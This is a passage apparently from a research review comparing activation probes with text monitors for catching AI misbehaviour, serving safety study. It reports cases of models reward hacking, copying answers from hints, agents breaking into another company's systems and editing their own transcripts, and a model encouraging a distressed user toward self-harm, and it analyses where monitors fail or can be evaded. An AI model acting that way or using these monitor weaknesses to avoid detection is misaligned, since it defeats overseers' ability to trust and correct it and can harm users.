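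The probe's advantage is less consistent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on the threshold. On StrongReject, the probe scored higher than the best text monitor for two of the five models and about the same for two more. For the fifth, a version of Llama, the probe scored 54.2 and the benchmark's own classifier scored 61.1. Part of the gap in F1 may therefore come from poorly set thresholds on the text classifiers.

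### Unfaithful reasoning

A chain of thought is unfaithful if it does not accurately show how the model reached its answer. For example, a model may choose an answer because of a hint in the prompt, then write a derivation that never mentions the hint. Illegible reasoning, which a monitor cannot follow at all, is a different problem. Chan and colleagues inspected thousands of their samples and found coherent English throughout, but the reasoning often suggested the opposite of what the model then did. In one case, a model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. In other cases, reasoning that looked dangerous ended in a refusal.

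These mismatches are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they seem. In most of the samples, the researchers cut the reasoning short, so the model may not yet have decided to refuse. The models also sample their tokens, so the same reasoning could lead to a refusal on one run and to instructions on the next.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways to find out a model's answer while it is still reasoning: probing its activations, interrupting it to force an answer, and using a text monitor to check whether the reasoning has indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, whose questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the text monitor could not identify the answer until later. On harder questions, the probe's confidence and the text monitor's accuracy rose together.

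Activations therefore revealed the answer before the text did when the model had settled on it early and the rest of the reasoning added little. When the model needed the reasoning to find the answer, a probe had no conclusion to read in advance. If misbehaviour follows the same pattern, a probe might catch a simple lie well before a text monitor does, but give little extra warning of a plan that takes pages to work out.

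Forced answers, which are outputs, also beat the text monitor on easy questions. A developer who can interrupt the model could get much of the same early warning without reading activations, but would have to generate a short answer at every check.

### What training and the prompt contribute

The probe in Chan and colleagues' experiment had an advantage over GPT-4.1-nano because it was trained on thousands of the target model's own outcomes. This training is not enough by itself, since ModernBERT had it too and still did worse than GPT-4.1-nano on two of the three benchmarks. However, ModernBERT has far more parameters than the probe and may have overfitted to a few hundred requests, and its SORRY-Bench score varied widely between runs. The researchers also tried to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the task, which would have been a stronger comparison, but OpenAI's moderation system blocked the data.

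Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested simpler text classifiers on nine tasks that involve analysing a model's reasoning. In one task, a monitor reads part of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, the team generated 50 continuations from the end of each excerpt and kept only the cases where at least 45 agreed. They also balanced the lengths of the two groups, because longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end.

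Every kind of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on problems unlike its training data. Monitors using GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing, mostly because they nearly always predicted that Qwen was about to stop. But across the seven main tasks, a classifier that only counted words in the text was among the best methods on unfamiliar data, along with one design of probe. Much of the apparent benefit of reading activations may therefore come from training on the right examples. Chan and colleagues could easily have checked this by training a word-count classifier on the same outcomes as their probe.

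The request itself also predicts the answer, because there are some requests the model usually refuses. The probe's F1 was already about 50 with none of the reasoning as input, and it rose steadily to between 75 and 80 with all of it. A classifier trained only on the requests might match the probe's initial F1, and it could give its warning before the model computed anything. Only the probe's improvement over that initial F1 can count as new warning during the response.

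Chan and colleagues also tested how far ahead probes could predict the model's answer. They let s1.1-7B reason for up to 4,000 tokens, or about 240 sentences on average, and trained probes to predict the answer it would give later. After 30 to 40 sentences, these probes predicted the answer 50 sentences ahead with an F1 between 50 and 60. After five sentences or fewer, their F1 for distant answers was only 35 to 40, which is probably no better than calling every answer safe.

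A probe trained only to predict the answer that comes immediately after the reasoning predicted answers further ahead better than probes trained specifically to do so. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often settles on an answer early. Another possible reason is that each specially trained probe had much less training data, since each request supplies only one example for a given starting point and distance ahead.

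The researchers tested only probes on these forecasts. A text monitor reading the same 30 sentences might have predicted the answer just as well.

### Reward hacking, token by token

Some reward hacks are easier to see in the text than others. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit surface features, such as length or flattery, from those that invent reasoning, manipulate a judge or tamper with the environment. A text monitor can detect an agent rewriting a test but may not be able to tell invented reasoning from genuine reasoning.

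Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor that scores every token:

1. Fine-tune one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.
2. Record both copies' activations in the last four layers and train a sparse autoencoder for each layer.
3. Train a logistic classifier to tell from the autoencoder's features which copy produced each token.
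4. For a new response, average the classifier's probabilities over all the tokens and layers, and flag the response if the average is at least 0.5.

They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Falcon with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then tested the monitor on further copies trained on data containing 5 to 90 per cent reward hacking. The average probability generally rose with the share of reward hacking, although it levelled off in Qwen.

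During the reasoning, the signal in Llama was strongest near the start and then faded. In Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon it came late when the share of hacking data was small and was spread more evenly when the share was large.

This signal may not represent reward hacking. The classifier learned to tell two fine-tuned copies apart, so it could use any consistent difference between them, including tone. Activations from the hacking copy were labelled as hacking even if the answer was honest.

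Wilhelm and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for the copies that had trained on hacking examples. But they calculated F1 separately for each copy, and a monitor that can't tell hacks from honest answers can still score well on a copy that nearly always hacks. If GPT-4o judged 80 per cent of a copy's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

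The researchers conclude that activations give an earlier signal than evaluating outputs, but GPT-4o read only finished answers. They did not give a text monitor the same partial reasoning, so they did not measure whether activations give warning before a text monitor would. The F1 scores are not evidence of early detection either, because they come from responses without reasoning, and the activation monitor averages over the whole answer before classifying it.

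### When the text is enough

*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* compares a probe with simple checks on the output, using a very small Qwen model trained to do arithmetic. The automatic checker used in training had a planted fault that made it also accept the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. Each prompt included that wrong total as a hint, and within about five training steps the model stopped calculating and copied the hint.

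A probe on the generated tokens detected copying from the hint with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint was right every time and needed no activations. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565. An attempt to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring the model to show its working failed because the model learned to do the sums honestly instead.

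Random sampling limits how well any monitor can do before the first token. Suppose a model hacks 30 per cent of the time on half of its prompts and 70 per cent of the time on the other half. The best possible AUROC before generation is then only 0.70, even for a monitor that outputs the exact probability for each prompt, because the outcome of each run still depends on which tokens are sampled.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) covers much larger models and more realistic work. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for agents. The hacks included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions when the models had been told to solve the problem. The team found a mean-difference direction using simple artificial examples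 of code. The ordinary web texts that activated it most were about cheating, such as designing computers to do well on speed tests. This suggests that the direction represents the idea of gaming a measure, but a model that merely discussed cheating might also activate it.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Copying a solution from memory is a likely example of a missed hack, because a model can present the solution as if it had just worked it out. Goodfire describes the monitoring as real-time, which is useful for stopping a hack in progress, but a probe that raises an alarm while the model is copying gives no advance warning. False alarms are also harder to measure because as few as 4 per cent of attempts were honest.

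Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model without using any model-written hacks. The monitor summarises the activations as movement between a few broad states. When later reinforcement learning increased hacking, the unchanged monitor detected the hacking and located it within the response. The states moved from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit, and then to implementing it. An alarm at the reasoning stage would come before the hack, though a text monitor might detect the same reasoning at the same time.

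Text monitors can also give warning before harm occurs. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning during training and exposed hacks early enough for engineers to fix the training environment. In a more serious case in July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, as the monitor was not running at the time.

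The agents had also tried to edit their own transcripts. According to Henry, the evaluator METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked. Editing a saved transcript does not change the activations that produced the original text, so the edits would not have affected a probe running while the agent wrote. Henry found no sign that anyone had read the activations, so we cannot tell from this incident which monitor would have warned first.

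### Drift in long conversations

Activations can also drift from turn to turn in a long conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations for each one. The Assistant Axis is the direction in activation space from the average of these characters to the model's normal assistant persona.

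The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about coding or writing, the activations stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved well away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature.

The input explains much of this movement. Lu and colleagues used a small embedding model to turn each user message into numbers. These numbers explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a reply's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. An input monitor could therefore predict much of the drift before the model replied.

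Lu and colleagues measured a model's activations while it played a character and answered a harmless question, then sent it a harmful request. Across 2,750 opening turns and 440 requests, the further the activations in the first reply were from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in the rate of harmful replies.

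The drift came before the harm but may not have caused it, because the instruction to play the character was still in the conversation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant persona, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. A text monitor could have told them apart by reading the instruction.

In the longer case studies, the replies became more harmful as the activations drifted. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. As the activations moved slowly away from the assistant end, Llama went from giving cautious replies to claiming a special relationship with the user, and finally encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. Someone reading the conversation could have seen the replies getting worse. The measurement is also an average over all the tokens in a reply, so it isn't available until the reply is finished.

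Stronger evidence that the axis affects behaviour comes from activation capping, which prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation vector has a position of 2, the formula adds 3v and moves it to 5. If its position is above 5, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Capping acts on every token as the model writes, so it does not need to detect a problem in advance.

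The best value of τ for capping may be a poor alarm threshold, because it was close to the average position of ordinary assistant replies. If those positions are spread evenly around the average, an alarm set at that value would flag about half of ordinary replies.

### A fair test of lead time

One monitor can raise its alarm earlier than another just because its threshold is lower. For example, suppose two monitors calculate the same score, which rises from 0 by 1 every 100 tokens in bad responses. In good responses, the highest score is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A monitor with a threshold of 1.28 flags 10 per cent of good responses and raises its alarm at token 128 of a bad one. A monitor with a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of good responses and raises its alarm at token 233. The first monitor appears to have a lead of 105 tokens, although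 both use the same information.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes comparing activation alarms for agents with what an observer could see at the same point. It also warns that beating one text model does not prove that the activations contain privileged information, since a better text model might close the gap. A fair test of lead time within a response would go as follows:

1. Mark the token at which the harm begins in each bad response.
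2. Train the probe and the text monitor on the same labelled outcomes.
3. At regular intervals, give both monitors the same prefix, including any system prompt. The text monitor reads the words, and the probe reads the activations for those words.
4. Set the thresholds so that both monitors raise an alarm at some point in the same share of good responses, such as 1 per cent.
5. Record each monitor's first alarm in every bad response, and report the share of bad responses caught at least 50, 100 or 200 tokens before the harm.

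The false positive rate in step 4 must apply to whole responses. If a monitor checks each response 50 times, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag 39 per cent of good responses. Many of its alarms in bad responses will then be early by luck, which probably explains the robot probe's apparent lead of 182 steps. Step 5 includes misses because an average over only the successful alarms would favour a monitor that catches two easy cases very early over one that catches nine out of ten slightly later.

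Some of the good responses should also be to harmful requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses "refusal twins", copies of harmful conversations in which the model refuses. In one test, the model refused as soon as there was evidence of misuse. A text monitor with a threshold set to flag 10 per cent of ordinary harmless conversations flagged between 80 and 96 per cent of these twins. It apparently raised its early alarms because of what the user had asked for, regardless of what the model then did. A probe could make the same mistake, and a test with only ordinary conversations as good cases would count it as a success.

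The BashArena comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues comes close to testing whether activations give warning before the text does, because their EFC probe and the text monitors scored the same steps. The probe had higher recall than every text monitor for every agent. To measure lead time, they would need to give the text monitors the agent's system prompt, set the thresholds on whole episodes instead of single steps, and record which monitor raised an alarm first.

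## How accurate do activation monitors stay in use, and what do they add to text monitors?

A monitor's test scores describe one model at one time, but an engineer may fit a probe once and rely on it for months while the company updates the model and users start conversations that nobody planned for. The probe can become less accurate without any obvious sign. Even a probe that stays accurate will usually raise far more false alarms than true ones, because bad responses are rare. Probes are therefore most useful for choosing which cases a slower text monitor should read. This works well for harmful requests, but there is much less evidence for misalignment, and adding information from a model's internals to a good text monitor has so far brought small gains or none.

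### Old features on new occasions

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders fitted to one model work on a retrained version of it. They trained autoencoders on six base models, which had learned only to predict text, then applied them to the chat versions that developers had made by further training. Changing the input text increased the reconstruction error more than changing the model's weights did. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 per cent when the text changed from pretraining documents to chat conversations, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the chat model replaced the base model.

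An autoencoder can still reconstruct activations well when its features have started to activate on different occasions. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got between 0.1 and 0.5. For example, if each model has 100 active features and 33 are shared, the ratio is 33/167, or about 0.2.

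In Gemma 2 2B, a monitor that watched features chosen on the base model would have been watching mostly the wrong ones in the chat model. For each model, the team listed the 64 features whose response to harmful requests most exceeded their response to harmless ones, and the two lists had only five features in common. When the team built a direction from the chat model's list and removed it from that model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 100 to about 10 per cent. With the base model's list, it fell only to about 70 per cent.

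Turning a base model into a chatbot changes it more than most updates do, but smaller changes aren't necessarily safe. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports worse damage from ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. After the fine-tuning, the old autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately than a list of zeros, and about 80 per cent of its features no longer matched.

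Engineers can refit an autoencoder after each update. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) argues that refitting can restore accurate reconstruction but does not guarantee that individual features stay organised as before, so an alarm attached to one feature may have to be moved to another. Probes need refitting too, and Nghiem and colleagues fitted a separate regressor for each model. Refitting a probe for harmful requests is easy because the labels describe the prompts and stay correct when the model changes. It is harder to refit a probe for lies about a model's own goals or beliefs, because the examples need new labels for each new model.

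### A direction that flips during a conversation

A probe can also fail while the weights stay the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with Gemma 3 27B:

1. Write yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.
2. Add each possible answer in turn, record the activations at "Yes" or "No", and train a logistic probe to separate true answers from false ones.
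3. Replay a conversation to the model, ask further questions and apply the same probe.

They summarised the results with a margin, the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, summed over the questions. If the true answer to one question scores 2 and the false one −1, the margin for that question is 3. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −3, and the probe rates the false answer as the true one.

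The first conversation included a statement that it was "opposite day" and two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, and a similar probe for ethics also flipped. The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give rather than the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the expected answer changed.

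The improved probe still flipped in other conversations, including one where the model discussed its own consciousness and one where it began by explaining chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about those subjects but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. An engineer who checked the probe during such a conversation by asking about known facts would wrongly conclude that it still worked.

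Gemma's answers changed along with the activations. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent with no conversation to zero after one, while its accuracy on general science fell from 99 to 95 per cent. A text monitor with the correct facts could have caught the false answers, which the probe would have passed.

The model seems to be playing a role. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. A science fiction story changed the readings much less than a conversation in which the model appeared to have made the claims itself. It made little difference whether Gemma or the researchers had written Gemma's side of the conversation. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in the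 4-billion one, so the problem may be worse in larger models. But the researchers tested only a few conversations, many of them strange.

### The scholar from 1500

A single instruction can have a similar effect. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labelled 41 to 89 per cent of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with a baseline of 3 to 6 per cent. The outputs of truth probes shifted in the same direction, so the probes would not have exposed the false answers.

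Ghosh then tested whether the models used the truth direction to produce their answers. If d is a direction of length 1, this formula removes it from an activation vector h:

h ← h − (h·d)d.

Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13 per cent. If the persona raised the share of period falsehoods that a model accepts from 5 to 65 per cent, a 13 per cent reduction in that 60-point effect would still leave the model accepting about 57 per cent of them. The output of a probe at the position of the generated answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe's direction accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect.

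The probes therefore seem to detect something that accompanies the answer but does little to cause it. Such a signal can still predict the answer well, but only while the two are correlated, and further training or an unusual prompt could end that correlation. Ghosh is fairly confident that the effect exists in at least four model families but less certain of the mechanism. Removing one direction might also leave the same information elsewhere in the activations.

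Harabor, Ye and colleagues found a similar gap in *Ghost Hunt* between reading a model's activations and controlling its behaviour. They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with a direction built from the questions in Anthropic's defection probes, but it worked no better than random directions. They were testing whether the direction could change behaviour, so the result does not show that it is useless for detection.

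A model can also represent other traits differently when it plays a character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that the directions extracted for traits such as assertiveness differed between personas, as did the performance of probes built from them. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations move a model away from its usual assistant persona, so a probe fitted to ordinary assistant replies may be least reliable in the conversations that most need monitoring. But *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes a more stable direction in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B, which kept tracking which tasks the models chose even when their prompts and situations changed.

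Training can also produce models whose bad behaviour such monitors miss.

### One hundred bad responses in a million

Suppose a deception probe with a recall of 73 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent monitors a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 73 of them and misses 27. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 138 is genuine.

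Reviewing all 10,072 alarms at five minutes each would take a person about 840 hours. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported much higher recall for their deception probe at the same false positive rate, but did not consider it good enough for a robust defence.

A slower text monitor can check the flagged responses first. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of bad responses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's. The table compares ways of using the two monitors. The fourth row uses a looser probe, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. This would raise the probe's recall to 95 per cent if its scores for good and bad responses were normally distributed with equal spread.

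| Arrangement | Responses the text monitor reads | Bad responses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0 | 73 | 9,999 |
| Text monitor alone | 1,000,000 | 80 | 9,999 |
| Probe, then text monitor | 10,072 | 58 | 100 |
| Looser probe, then text monitor | 100,085 | 76 | 1,000 |
| Alarm if either one flags | 1,000,000 | 95 | 19,898 |

With the original threshold, the two stages leave about 158 alarms, of which more than a third are genuine. A person could review them in about 13 hours. The text monitor reads only 1 per cent of the responses, but the system now misses 42 of the 100 bad ones, because both monitors must flag a response before anyone sees it. The looser probe recovers most of the missed responses, but running the text monitor then costs ten times as much. Even then, the text monitor can't catch a bad response that the probe doesn't flag.

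It is probably too optimistic to assume that the two monitors make independent mistakes, since a short story about a con artist, for example, might set off both. If the text monitor wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the probe's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 false alarms would remain instead of 100.

The problem gets worse as the probe ages. Suppose an update raises the probe's scores on ordinary responses by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the old threshold now flags 3.4 per cent of these responses, and the number of false alarms rises from 9,999 to about 34,000. An operator would notice the extra alarms. If the scores fell instead, the probe would raise fewer alarms and miss more lies, and the operator could mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

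### A cheap first stage for harmful requests

A probe costs very little to run because the deployed model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that theirs takes about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors of comparable accuracy. (A probe that needs a follow-up question costs more, because the model has to process the extra text.)

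Their probe looks for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those asking for medical or investment advice. These conversations may involve neither a harmful request nor a misaligned model. They trained the probe on artificial examples, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested it on six other data sets. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it considerably.

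McKenzie and colleagues then sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two monitors' scores. This worked better than either monitor alone for the same computing budget. It helped even when the language model was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes.

Their method for choosing uncertain cases would not work when bad cases are rare. They picked the cases with scores closest to the median, which is sensible in their test sets because half of the examples are high-stakes. If only 100 responses in a million are bad, the responses near the median are ordinary, so the text monitor would be checking cases that nobody suspects. An operator should instead send it the highest-scoring cases, as in the table above.

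*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for a real service, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. Probes trained on short prompts did not work well on long ones, and training directly on long prompts took more than ten times the resources.

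One reason is that averaging token scores dilutes a short harmful passage more as the prompt gets longer. If ten harmful tokens each score 5 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead takes the highest weighted average from any ten-token window, which is 5 for both prompts if the harmful tokens are consecutive.

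The paper combines the probe with a language model using two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. The probe alone made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash did at classifying the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. The paper also reports a combination that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That combination must have sent Flash fewer or shorter prompts to be so cheap.

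Google drew on these results for the misuse probes it now runs on Gemini. However, the improvements did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the probe. Kramár and colleagues also cite Cunningham and colleagues, who likewise found that probes on Anthropic's Claude are a promising way to detect misuse and jailbreaks with little compute. One of those probes keeps a running average of its token scores, weighting each new score equally with the average so far, and takes the highest value the average reaches. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, a later version combines activations from several layers and scores the text as it arrives.

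Misuse is easier to monitor than misalignment because people can usually tell from reading a prompt whether it asks for help with a cyberattack. They can therefore collect thousands of reliable labels and measure how often the probe is wrong. The online essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* supports using probes to detect jailbreaks, but argues that testing them on internal deception, which the output text alone cannot reveal, will require better methods. The savings on Gemini show that a two-stage system can work, but they don't measure how many hidden lies it would catch.

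### Adding internals to a text monitor

A better test of lie detection comes from a July 2026 contest among 19 teams, including EleutherAI. Teams had to detect false statements by Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, including versions fine-tuned to lie in different styles. In one category, the detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a small trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities.

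In EleutherAI's text-only detector, the judge first answered the question without seeing the suspect's answer. It then rewrote the suspect's answer as a list of factual claims and decided whether the answer was deceptive. For the second category, the team added two signals from the suspect model. For the first, they asked the suspect whether its own answer, presented as another model's, was accurate and honest, and measured the probability it gave to "no" rather than "yes". The second was a linear probe, used only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check.

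The table gives the AUROC of both detectors on the contest's two validation sets.

| Validation set and model | Text only | With internals |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, Nemotron | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Iris, Qwen | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| Iris, Gemma | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Notus, Nemotron | 0.923 | 0.905 |
| Notus, Qwen | 0.872 | 0.932 |
| Notus, Gemma | 0.859 | 0.871 |
| Average | 0.926 | 0.945 |

Adding internals raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, but made the detector slightly worse on one of the six tests. Average balanced accuracy rose more, from 0.832 to 0.890. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gain in AUROC, from about 0.95 with text alone to about 0.97 with internals.

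Even this gain may not come from activations. The self-assessment used output probabilities and applied to every case, whereas the probe contributed only to some. The largest improvement, on Qwen and Notus, also fits EleutherAI's observation that Qwen was good at judging its own conversations when they were presented as someone else's. The same approach did not work on the other models.

EleutherAI restricted the probe because its probes had proved unreliable. After the contest, the team tested five of them on a wider range of lies, and each one scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones on at least one data set. Averaging such a probe with a text monitor would worsen results on those data sets. The team suggests instead using several narrow probes, such as one that detects inaccurate replies and one that detects whether the model changed its mind, and letting a language model decide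 when each signal is relevant.

Text monitors also make mistakes, partly because they depend on knowing what the monitored model knows. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions, half of which Gemma 3 27B could answer reliably and half of which it always got wrong. The team paired every question with the same reply, in which Gemma said it did not know, so the reply was false for the first half and true for the second. Three judges still distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by guessing that Gemma knew whatever they knew. When a denial was about the model itself and there was no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance.

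Most of the lies in the contest were false statements about the world, which favoured text monitors. A probe might add much more in an audit for hidden goals, which would contain more of the denials that the judges could only guess about. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did distinguish such denials, but so did the models' own output probabilities. EleutherAI doubts that anyone can detect lies robustly without looking inside the model, despite its own success with text. FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) goes further, arguing that text monitoring has structural limits and that methods based on model internals are more promising.

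Auditing results have not yet confirmed this. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that in AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), tools that read a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit models for alignment problems. An auditing agent has a harder job than a two-stage monitor because it must decide which tool to use and what the readings mean. It could lose a useful signal at either step, so the result doesn't show that the activations lacked the information.
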